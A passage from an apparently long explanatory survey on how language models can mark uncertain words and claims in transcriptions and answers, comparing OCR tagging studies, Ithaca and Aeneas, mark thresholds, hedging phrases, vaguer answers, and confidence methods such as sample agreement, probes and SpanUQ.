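But the marks can't have covered most of the mistakes. On 55 handwritten pages that Beskorovainyi could compare with a published edition, the median accuracy was only 34% of words, or about 66 wrong words per hundred. Even if each of the 3.9 marks per hundred words had fallen on a different wrong word, they would have covered about 6% of the errors. This figure is rough because the two numbers come from different sets of pages and a mark can apply to more than one word. Editions also modernise spelling, which makes some correct readings look wrong. When Beskorovainyi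 allowed for this on one article, accuracy rose from 48% to 74%. At that level, 3.9 marks would still cover at most 15% of the errors.

The archive often holds both Tsiolkovsky's manuscript and a typed copy, which models read much more accurately. Beskorovainyi matched 1,759 handwritten pages with typed ones and used the agreement between the two transcripts to estimate accuracy. Where a published edition was available, the estimate was 35% and the true figure 34%. He didn't check whether words marked "[?]" were wrong more often than unmarked ones, but someone could do so with the same pairs by comparing how often the typed copy contradicts each kind.

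### How many errors the marks catch

The closest thing to a proper measurement is in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to put tags around the parts of a transcription that are likely to be unreliable. According to Paper Notes' summary, they tested it on 2,048 images of book text, artificially damaged by, for example, blurring or covering parts of them. The model tagged 62% of the words it got wrong. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of tagged words that were wrong, was 0.685. These figures imply that about 77% of the tagged words were wrong.

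The model's accuracy was about 84%, so a page of a thousand words would look roughly like this:

| | Wrong words | Right words |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 100 | 30 |
| Not tagged | 60 | 810 |

A proofreader who checked only the 130 tagged words would find 100 of the 160 errors. The other 60 would remain, leaving about 7% of the untagged words wrong.

Models without this training did far worse. The summary gives F1 scores of 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.21 for Claude Opus 4. All three models are now old, and the summary doesn't give their prompts. A low score could mean that a model tagged very little or that it tagged the wrong words.

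Guan and colleagues' tags show the model's final judgement, whereas Dow wanted an underdot to show the state of the ink. Under their rule, a badly blurred word should have no tag if the model works it out correctly from context. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) is closer to Dow. It tests models on damaged images of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, and labels which parts of each image are still reliable. The choice of rule matters when a model "corrects" clear text, for example by changing a name on a legible page. A mark based on damage would not flag that change, but Guan and colleagues' rule would require a tag.

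Tests by historians and archives show that current models can use doubt marks, and that they sometimes invent text even when told not to. But nobody seems to have measured well how often the words that ordinary assistants mark "[?]" in real archives are wrong, or how many errors they leave unmarked.

Asking a model to check its transcript afterwards may not help much either. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025) had models from 2024 check their transcripts against the images and correct them. GPT-4o's character error rate on one set of nineteenth-century documents fell from 61% to 52%, still far too high to be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on modern English handwriting rose from 1.75% to 8.55%. Newer models may well do better, but a model that replaces correct readings with wrong ones when it checks its work can't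 reliably judge which readings to mark as uncertain.

### Ithaca and Aeneas

When letters are missing altogether, a model has to restore them from context alone. Google DeepMind and its university partners have built two systems for this, Ithaca for Greek inscriptions and Aeneas for Latin ones. A historian types in the surviving text and marks the gap, and the system returns a ranked list of possible restorations, each with a probability.

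*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a neural network trained to predict hidden letters in tens of thousands of published inscriptions. The team tested it by hiding stretches of up to ten letters. Ithaca also estimates where and when an inscription was written, and highlights the words that most influenced its answers.

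| Who restored the text | First choice exactly right |
|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25% |
| Ithaca alone | 62% |
| Historians with Ithaca | 72% |

The correct restoration was among Ithaca's top twenty suggestions 78% of the time, so historians who could see the suggestions came close to the best result possible by choosing from the list. They must often have rejected Ithaca's first suggestion for a better one lower down, which they couldn't have done if it had printed a single answer in square brackets.

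Aeneas, described in *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (2025), also retrieves parallels. It represents each inscription's wording and historical setting as a list of numbers, then finds the inscriptions with the most similar numbers. A historian can read these parallels and judge whether they support the restoration. Editors such as Kirchner required this kind of evidence before they would print a restoration. Aeneas can use a photograph to work out where an inscription came from, but it restores text from the words alone.

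It can also handle gaps of unknown length. For gaps of up to ten letters, its top twenty suggestions included the correct text 73% of the time when it was given the length and 58% when it wasn't. In the other 27% and 42% of cases, every suggestion was wrong.

In a trial of Aeneas, 23 historians found its parallels a useful starting point for research in 90% of cases. Their confidence in their answers rose by 44%, and the answers also improved. Historians working with Aeneas restored texts and identified the texts' origins better than either the historians or Aeneas did alone.

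These tests favour text that resembles other inscriptions, because a system that has learned the usual formulas will restore them well. A model trained on those formulas could easily repeat the mistake Dow made with his fourteen lines. Comparing its restoration with parallel inscriptions wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they would all contain the phrases the mason had left out.

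## Choosing the unit and the marks for model answers

Ithaca and Aeneas fill gaps that a historian has already identified. In an ordinary answer, nobody has identified the doubtful words, so a developer has to decide how much text one mark should cover and what the mark should mean.

### Token, name, claim or sentence

Suppose a model is sure of everything in this sentence except the year: "Ellen Harcastle, a Scottish-born botanist, died in 1931."

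| Unit | The sentence with its mark | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ... died in 193[1?] | Can separate a firm decade from a doubtful last digit | Tokens often break words in odd places |
| Name or number | ... died in 1931 (?) | Shows the reader what to look up | Some doubts don't concern a name or number |
| Claim | ... {died in 1931} (?) | Someone can check it as true or false | Claims share words, so they are hard to mark in running text |
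| Sentence | Probably, Ellen Harcastle, a Scottish-born botanist, died in 1931. | Easy to write and read | Also casts doubt on her birthplace and profession |

Marking individual tokens by their probabilities can mislead readers about which facts are uncertain, although it is convenient because the model already computes those probabilities. A token can have a low probability just because the model could have worded the fact differently, for example with "passed away" instead of "died". A token in a wrong name can also have a high probability. Once the model has written "Hend", it may give "erson" a probability close to 1, even if the person's name was Hendry.

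A mark on a name or number avoids these problems, and it can be narrower than a hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) points out that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves the reader guessing whether the day, the month or the year is doubtful. A question mark after "10" would show that it's the day. But if the model isn't sure whether Harcastle taught a colleague or the colleague taught her, both names are right and the mark has to go on "taught".

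Researchers who work on long answers mostly use claims as the unit. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats an answer as a list of independently verifiable claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) shows why a sentence is too large a unit. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" makes claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth, and a model may be uncertain only about the date. Their system has the model split its answer into claims and then rate them. Someone still has to decide how finely to split the answer, since the date could count as one claim or three.

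A mark can also show a point in the text rather than a span. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an "uncertain" tag whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The tag shows where the doubt arose, and a program can respond by searching for evidence before the model finishes. But there is no closing tag, so the mark doesn't show which words are in doubt.

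It is probably best to store confidence for each claim but print the mark on the word that someone would have to change if the claim were wrong ("1931" in the example).

### Marks for different kinds of doubt

Several of the editors' distinctions have a natural counterpart in an answer:

| The model's position | Nearest editorial sign | How the answer could show it |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls the year only weakly | Underdot | She died in 1931 (?). |
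| It worked the year out from other facts | Square brackets | She was born in about 1868, judging by her graduation at 24 in 1892. |
| Two years are about equally likely | Rival readings in the apparatus | She died in 1931 or 1932. |
| It knows that something is missing, and how much | Counted dots in brackets | The society had three founders: Harcastle, Ross and a third, whom I cannot name. |

An inferred claim should come with the evidence behind it, because a reader may otherwise count that evidence twice. If the model inferred that Harcastle was born in Scotland because it knew she studied at Edinburgh, her birthplace is no extra evidence that the Edinburgh student was the same woman. The plain M in "Marius" could mislead anyone studying where Marius lived in the same way.

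Giving two possible answers is often better than giving one and marking it as uncertain. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.4 and 1932 a probability of 0.35, then "1931 or 1932" has a 0.75 chance of being right. Tests may not give credit for this, though. Ellinger and Groh, for example, treat "either A or B" as an answer they can't evaluate.

When an answer states how many founders are missing, the reader knows that a list of two is incomplete and knows how many names to look for.

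The analogy with editing fails in one important respect, because an editor and other scholars can go back to a page, while a model answering from memory has none. If a reader asks again, the model may give a different answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Kalai. To check "1931 (?)", the reader needs a separate source, such as an obituary.

So a mark in such an answer is closer to Dow's question mark on a restoration, which gave the editor's final judgement. It can't work like the underdot. The size of a gap is also less certain. An editor can measure a hole, but a count such as "three founders" comes from the model's memory and may also be wrong.

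A model's account of where a claim came from may also be invented. A model that says it "recalls" a date may have guessed it from similar biographies. Marks that don't depend on such reports are safer. Readers can see two alternatives for themselves and can judge an inference whose grounds are in the text. A bare question mark needs only a probability. A model answering from a document or search results can also cite the passage it found unclear.

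### What the question mark should mean

A developer can give a mark a more exact meaning than Youtie found in the underdot by working out when it is worth printing.

Suppose an unmarked error carries a penalty of 4, because the reader may rely on it. A marked claim carries a penalty of 1, whether it is true or false, because the reader stops to check it. An unmarked true claim carries none. If the model's confidence in a claim is p, the expected penalty is 4(1 − p) for leaving it unmarked and 1 for marking it. The two are equal when p is 0.75, so the model should mark any claim with confidence below that.

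For the botanist's date, at 0.4, the expected cost is 2.4 without a mark and 1 with one. For her university, at 0.9, it is 0.4 without a mark and still 1 with one. Over the five claims in the biography, the totals are:

| What the model marks | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 |
| Only the date | 2.2 |
| Every claim | 5.0 |

Marking everything is worse than marking nothing. Omitting the date would be better than marking it only if leaving it out harmed the reader by less than 1.

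The general rule needs two quantities. Let B be the benefit of marking a false claim, which is the cost of an unmarked error minus the cost of a marked one. Let N be the nuisance of marking a true claim, which is the cost of a marked truth minus the cost of an unmarked one. Marking has an expected gain of (1 − p)B − pN, which is positive when

p < B / (B + N).

In the example, B is 3 and N is 1, so the threshold is 0.75. If the penalty for an unmarked error is 12, as it might be for someone checking facts for an encyclopaedia, B is 11 and the threshold rises to about 0.92. If the penalty is only 2, the threshold falls to 0.5.

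The rewards that Guo and colleagues used in training show the same trade-off. A right answer earned 5 points without the tag and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the tag and earned 0 with it. These four outcomes are in the same order as in OpenAI's ranking. B is therefore 2 and N is 1.5, so tagging an answer raised the expected reward only when confidence was below about 0.57. Guo and colleagues also penalised answers with more than two tags.

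With a threshold, the mark can have a printed definition, such as "(?) means less than a 75% chance of being right". Dow's question mark never had one. Readers can also work out from the definition that an unmarked claim may have up to a 25% chance of being wrong, which is more than many people would expect of a plain statement. A developer who finds that risk too high can raise the threshold, but more claims will then have question marks.

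### How many grades of doubt

With a single mark, a claim scored 0.7 looks the same as one scored 0.1. Extra grades would show the difference, but only if readers can tell the grades apart.

People seem to read hedged sentences very differently. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models word answers at five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. They paid five people to rate the confidence of each of 10,000 answers from 0 to 100. For each level, they set a normal range of one standard deviation either side of the average rating given by the raters who had followed the instructions most reliably. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings fell inside these ranges. Roughly two thirds would have if everyone had read the sentences as the reliable raters did. Some of the other raters were careless and gave refusals a score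 of 100, so the figure exaggerates the real disagreement. But Tao and colleagues think that careful people can differ too, and that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

Averages look tidier, but some phrases still get the same or nearly the same value. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined older studies in which people put numbers on 115 phrases. On average, people placed "I think" at 0.63, "likely" at 0.66, "very likely" at 0.85, and both "almost certain" and "absolutely certain" at 0.92. The ten or so phrases they print fall into about three groups.

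Two or three grades are therefore probably the limit for words, and Dow also stopped at three. None of these researchers directly tested how many levels of the same mark a reader can tell apart. A developer could start with one question mark and perhaps add a second grade for claims that are more likely wrong than right. The exact confidence can stay in the stored version.

### Words, numbers and tags

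The same doubt can appear as a word, a number or a tag. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares "might" with a score from 1 to 5 and with "I don't know". Words suit conversation best, and OpenAI preferred them to percentages in its 2025 rules. Words would work even if a model used them differently from people, provided it used each one consistently. Someone could then measure how often the claims it marked "probably" were right and interpret the word accordingly.

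Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested hedging phrases as a measure of confidence on seven models and seven sets of questions. For each phrase, they measured the share of answers containing it that were right, then checked how well that share predicted accuracy on other questions. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points on new questions from the same set and about 18 on questions from a different set. When the models stated their confidence as a number, the error was about 17 points.

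The 8-point figure overstates how well the words did, because Liu and colleagues had already fitted each phrase to the model's results but took the numbers at face value. GPT-4o did better with numbers (8 points) than with words carried over to other questions (12 points). A phrase's accuracy also tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole set, so "fairly certain" may describe quite different chances of being right on an easy test and a hard one.

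Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's uncertainty words at least match its own confidence. They estimated that confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the first. Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they also found that a phrase's meaning shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within a task and 0.26 across tasks.

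The models ranked the phrases consistently across tasks, even though the exact values changed, but most of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. With it included, Qwen3-32B's rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though one small model's didn't fall at all. This is a good argument for a single mark, because models seem to distinguish hedging from not hedging far more reliably than "probably" from "possibly".

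Duan and colleagues report the most striking mismatch. They fitted a value to each phrase from GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to science questions. "Very likely" came out at 0.355, far below the human value of 0.85 and also below the model's own 0.71 for "I think". "Likely" came out at zero. Every GPT-4o figure in the table is a multiple of 1/31, which suggests that the figures are ranks or rescaled scores. They may therefore not be directly comparable with human probabilities, though the order of the phrases is still odd.

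Whether words or numbers work better depends on the model. Tao and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They turned hedges into numbers with a small program trained on human ratings.

| Model, on short factual questions | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated numbers |
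|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Both models are now old, but a developer would have to run the same comparison on a new one before choosing.

Readers already have their own ideas of what words mean, and a tag or a defined question mark avoids that problem. A program can also find it easily. But somebody has to explain the mark to readers and teach the model to use it. Numbers are the best form for storage, because a developer can change the threshold later without asking the model again. But a number printed after every claim would clutter the text.

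### Saying less instead of marking

The strongest alternative to marking an uncertain span is to use less specific wording, such as "in the 1930s" instead of a marked "1931". The result is an ordinary true sentence that needs no legend and has no mark for a reader to overlook.

When a model gets a date wrong, the year is often still right. Ellinger and Groh shortened every overly precise date given by Ministral 3 3B, a small model, to just the year, and the share of those dates that were correct rose from 38% to 75%.

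*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) helped establish this line of work by scoring answers at several levels of detail. For "Who is the author of *The Golden Gate*?", the accepted answers range from "Alistair MacLean" to "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist". The instructions for making these lists exclude answers that anyone could give without knowing the book, such as "a writer", though "a novelist" comes close to being one.

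Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that automatically chooses how specific an answer should be. It samples 100 answers to a question, starts with the most common one, and adds similar answers until the group covers a chosen share of the samples. A model then writes a claim that fits the whole group. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the system first gave Kyiv, which was wrong, then a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, which was also wrong, and finally a major cultural centre of Ukraine, which was right.

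They also use the question of which US city is largest. A hedging model might answer "Possibly Los Angeles", while theirs gives "a coastal city". The vaguer answer is true of New York, the largest by population, but useless to a reader who wants the name. The hedged answer names the wrong city, but a reader who looked it up would soon find the right one.

Goren and colleagues measured how much information a claim loses when it is made vaguer. They counted how many people in a large database fit the claim, and defined its information as 1 − log(people who fit) / log(all people). "Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.4 million people and scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits nearly seven times as many and scores 0.28, so it keeps about 70% of the information. They also compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them, in answers from five models. When both methods kept the same amount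 of information, the vaguer versions had an error rate about 21% lower on average for biographies and 13% lower for a wider set of topics.

The advantage over deletion looks smaller in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Their system keeps each claim, makes it vaguer or omits it. For example, if the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't give the year, the system drops the year and keeps the rest. The researchers tested it on 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4. A supported claim scored 1, or 0.6 if the system had made it vaguer. An unsupported claim scored -1, and an omitted claim scored 0.

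| Policy | Average score per claim |
|---|---|
| Keep every claim | 0.846 |
| Give the whole answer or none of it | 0.607 |
| Delete weakly supported claims | 0.902 |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete | 0.913 |

The all-or-nothing policy did worst by far, but the last two policies are close. Huang and colleagues' other figures imply that the full system made only about 260 claims vaguer, or 2% of the total. The full system's small gain also depends on their choice of 0.6 as the value of a vaguer claim.

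Scoring rules can also make a model's answers too vague. Ellinger and Groh score a correct date by how much it narrows a period of 1,000 years, on a logarithmic scale where an exact day scores 1. Any error scores −1. Suppose the model is 40% sure that Harcastle died in 1931, 80% sure of the decade and 99% sure of the century.

| Answer | Score if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| In 1931 | 0.54 | −0.38 |
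| In the 1930s | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| In the twentieth century | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| No answer | – | 0 |

The century has the highest expected score, but few readers would prefer it to the decade. Ellinger and Groh found a similar problem when they compared answers under a rule that always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. They included generic answers such as "an author" to check for this effect, and these answers won more often than they lost against every model tested, including the ones Ellinger and Groh had trained.

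Making a claim vaguer also hides the model's uncertainty. A reader who sees "in the 1930s" can't tell whether the model had low confidence in the year or the answer only needed the decade, and never sees the model's best guess at the year. Goren and colleagues recommend that high-stakes systems tell users when they have made a claim less specific.

The choice depends on whether the vaguer claim still answers the question. "In the 1930s" is fine in a short biography, but someone searching a cemetery register by year would do better with "1931 (?)". For surnames, a mark is nearly always better. The model can also combine the two by marking the precise guess and plainly stating the part it is surer of. Ellinger and Groh suggest a similar combination as a next step.

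### The biography with its marks

The stored version of the botanist's biography could give each of the five claims its confidence, along with a vaguer form of the doubtful one:

```xml
Ellen Harcastle was a <claim p="0.95">Scottish-born</claim>
<claim p="0.95">botanist</claim> who studied at
<claim p="0.9">Edinburgh</claim> and worked mainly on
<claim p="0.9">mosses</claim>. She died in
<claim p="0.4" vaguer="in the 1930s" vaguer-p="0.8">1931</claim>.
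```

With the threshold at 0.75, an ordinary reader would see one mark and its definition:

> Ellen Harcastle was a Scottish-born botanist who studied at Edinburgh and worked mainly on mosses. She died in 1931 (?), or at least in the 1930s.
>
> (?) = less than a 75% chance of being right

For the encyclopaedia's fact-checker, the program could print the same record with the threshold at 0.92:

> Ellen Harcastle was a Scottish-born botanist who studied at Edinburgh (?) and worked mainly on mosses (?). She died in 1931 (?), or at least in the 1930s (?).
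>
> (?) = less than a 92% chance of being right

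## Estimating confidence for each span

Each claim in the stored biography of the botanist has a confidence, such as 0.4 for her year of death. A developer can get these numbers from the probabilities of the model's output tokens, agreement among several answers to the same question, the activity inside the model, or the model's stated confidence. Most of the studies below measure discrimination on the same scale as Tao and colleagues, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

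### Token probabilities

The simplest score for a claim is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, so long claims get low scores even when each token is highly probable. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the poor results of such methods on long answers to this effect. Averaging the token probabilities removes the effect of length, but a low probability may still mean only that several wordings were possible.

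*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) gives three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several words. The model may be uncertain which fact to give next, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study. There may also be several words for the same thing, or the model may be uncertain about the fact itself, which is the only good reason to mark a span.

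Suppose a model has written "His father was a" and gives the next word these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.36 | The word the model picks |
| physician | 0.24 | Same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.15 | Contradicts it |
| wealthy | 0.25 | Starts a different claim |

The raw probability of 0.36 makes "doctor" look doubtful. Fadeeva and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the words with the same meaning and divide by the total for all words that state the same kind of fact. This gives (0.36 + 0.24) / (0.36 + 0.24 + 0.15), or 0.8. They sort the ten most likely words into these groups using a small model that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another. To score a claim, they multiply the scores of its words, counting words such as "the" as 1.

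On English biographies from four models, this score had a discrimination of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product. It added only 3% to 8% to the running time, but it still misranks many claims. It also requires the probabilities of words the model didn't choose, and OpenAI's interface supplied only five alternatives per token at the time.

The system highlights the words of every claim that scores below a threshold. Claims often share words, so it leaves a word unhighlighted if the word also belongs to a reliable claim.

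### Agreement among samples

When a model makes up a detail, it often makes up a different one the next time. A program can therefore ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist:

> Karl Wendling was born in 1874 and studied at Leipzig.

The program splits the answer into two claims, usually with the help of another language model. It then samples ten more answers to the question and checks whether each one supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Nine of the ten answers give 1874 and one gives 1878. Four give Leipzig, three give Berlin, and three give no university.

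| | Born in 1874 | Studied at Leipzig |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that support it | 9 | 4 |
| Samples that contradict it | 1 | 3 |
| Samples that don't mention it | 0 | 3 |
| Supporting share of all samples | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Share that don't contradict it | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Supporting share of those that mention it | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The three scores for Leipzig differ because they treat silence differently, much as transcription projects can count a volunteer's "unclear" in several ways. With the threshold of 0.75 from the previous section, all three would put a mark on Leipzig and leave the year plain. The program can also store the alternatives:

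> University: Leipzig (4 of 10), Berlin (3 of 10), not stated (3 of 10)

An answer could then say "studied at Leipzig or Berlin", which gives the reader two places to look.

The program also needs a rule for what counts as a contradiction. German students often moved between universities, so Wendling may have attended both Berlin and Leipzig. If the program treats the two as compatible, the last two scores rise to 1, while the share of all samples that support the span stays at 0.4.

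In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared close equivalents of these three scores, using a small model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. They had five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, write 500 biographies and answer 400 questions about science and geography, with ten samples for each. For every model on both sets, the score that best separated true claims from false ones was the one that counted a sample against a claim if it didn't mention it, possibly because a model often leaves out facts it has learned only weakly.

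They also tested more elaborate methods. One builds a network that links each claim to the samples that support it, and gives well-connected claims a higher score. Another turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. The ranges below cover the five models and use the best version of each method. The last column applies the study's formulas to an answer with 25 claims in five sentences.

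| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with each sample | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Network of claims and samples | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Question about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Best method for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10–65 |

The simple comparison did about as well as the network with a third as many calls. Questions worked badly because many have more than one right answer. For example, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian and a writer, so a model may give different correct answers that seem inconsistent. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) combines agreement among samples with questions to the model about its own claims.

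Five samples were nearly as good as ten. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But the scores were poorly calibrated. The average gap between score and accuracy was rarely below 10 percentage points, so a score of 0.4 for Leipzig doesn't mean a 40% chance of being right. A developer who wants to print "less than a 75% chance" next to a question mark first has to measure how often claims with each score are correct.

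### Probes that flag invented names

As a model processes each token, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a name is invented. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The developer trains the weights on answers in which someone has labelled the errors.

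In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still generating its answer. They chose these details because each has clear boundaries, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each detail by searching the web for it, and the researchers treated anything it couldn't confirm as invented. Its labels agreed with a person's on 84% of 50 details. In a separate test, it found 729 of the 904 errors the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. The probes therefore learned from many wrong labels, and their test scores were calculated using labels with similar errors.

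The labels also cover whole spans, even though the error may be in only part of a span, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". Later in training, the probe therefore had to give a high score to only one token in an invented span, but a low score to every token in a genuine one.

Here is how well the methods discriminated on answers from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Maths |
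|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Adapters are small sets of extra weights inside the model, trained together with the probe. They improve detection but can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for such changes. The probes did well on sets of medical and maths questions that were not in their training data.

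The best probe caught 72% of the invented details in long factual answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. If 200 of 1,000 details were invented, the probe would flag 144 of them and miss the other 56. It would also flag 80 genuine details, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for products.

They also tried having the system stop and say "I don't know" as soon as a token's score was too high. Reducing false answers by a useful amount this way also removed about half of the correct answers. Marking the suspicious words instead would have kept those answers.

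The probes detect invented details, so they can miss a false connection between real ones, such as a wrong claim about who taught whom. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection, but it still scores individual tokens.

### SpanUQ

A program that uses token scores still has to decide where each mark should begin and end. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, describe a probe that finds the spans and scores them together. For the model Qwen3-14B, it works like this:

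1. The probe averages the activations from three of the model's forty layers. The researchers chose layers 22, 24 and 26 because uncertainty was easiest to detect in that region.
2. Thirty-two search slots look through the answer, and each tries to find one span. The slots share information, which helps them avoid choosing the same one. The design comes from a system that finds objects in photographs.
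3. Each slot outputs a start, an end, the probability that it has found a real span, and a doubt score from 0 to 1. The probe discards slots that probably found nothing. A typical answer has about fifteen spans.
4. The first scores go back into the search for a second round. The final doubt score is 70% of the second score plus 30% of the first.

Each slot's doubt score depends on the text between the boundaries the slot predicts, so training on the scores also improves the boundaries. Spans can overlap because each slot predicts its own start and end. Zhang and colleagues also tried a standard tagger that allows just one label per word, and only 4.6% of the spans it found were real.

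To produce the training labels, Qwen3-14B answered 20,000 prompts, including trivia questions, requests for biographies and "why" questions from Reddit, and then wrote 20 more answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answers into claims, recorded the position of each one, and judged whether each sample supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. A claim's label is the number of samples that contradicted it divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. With the ten samples above, Leipzig would get 3/7, or 0.43, and the birth year 0.1. The finished dataset has about 293,000 spans. The probe learns to predict these labels from the main answer alone.

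Zhang and colleagues kept 2,000 of the 20,000 prompts out of training and tested SpanUQ on them, counting a span as wrong if its label was at least 0.5. Separately, five people who had not seen the labels checked 2,000 spans against outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong. The right-hand column uses those judgements to show how many errors a reader would find by checking the 200 most doubtful spans in a set of 1,000 spans containing 186 errors.

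| Method | Discrimination, by sampling labels | Errors in the 200 most doubtful spans |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.94 | 102 |
| Simpler probe, given the correct boundaries | 0.88 | 84 |
| Spread of token probabilities | 0.60 | 64 |
| Agreement among samples, one score per answer | 0.81 | 57 |
| Stated confidence, one number per answer | 0.59 | 55 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 37 |

SpanUQ is clearly the best in both columns, but the right-hand column is a better guide to its usefulness. About half of its 200 marks would be on errors, covering 55% of all errors. Agreement among samples looks much better than token probabilities in the middle column but slightly worse in the right-hand one, probably because the labels also measure agreement among samples, which favours methods that do the same. Methods that give one score per answer also can't separate good spans from bad ones within an answer.

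SpanUQ found 97% of the spans, and 86% of the spans it reported were correct. Its combined score (F1) was 0.91, compared with 0.65 for the best fixed-length windows and 0.61 for whole sentences. But two spans counted as a match if they shared only 30% of the total stretch they covered, so some spans counted as correct could start or end several words away from the right place.

About 22% of the spans with labels of 0.5 or more were correct. In an audit of 45 of these correct spans, the samples actually disagreed on 40, so the model was uncertain even though its answer happened to be right. Marking such a span is still reasonable, because the reader can't rely on the model for that fact.

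### Asking the model

A program can prompt the model to rate its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. If token probabilities are available, the program can also prompt the model to judge whether each claim is true and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

Small models do poorly at judging their own claims. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B called 93.8% of its claims true, so its judgments barely distinguished the good claims from the rest. When Fadeeva and colleagues asked about individual claims, discrimination was between 0.53 and 0.61. Bouchard and colleagues found that stated confidence scores did worse than comparing claims with sampled answers, but better than turning claims into questions.

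Larger models vary too. In Tao and colleagues' test, GPT-5's stated confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while Claude Sonnet 4's did no better than guessing.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among samples shows that a model keeps giving the same answer, which may still be wrong. Suppose Wendling was born in 1875, but a widely copied obituary has 1874. A model trained on those copies would repeat the error. If nine out of ten samples gave 1874, the wrong year would get a confidence of 0.9, and taking a hundred samples wouldn't correct it.

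Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that stayed the same in all fifteen extra samples. They compared nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. These consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common in the larger models, while other errors were much rarer. They then used four models and two sets of questions to measure how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers.

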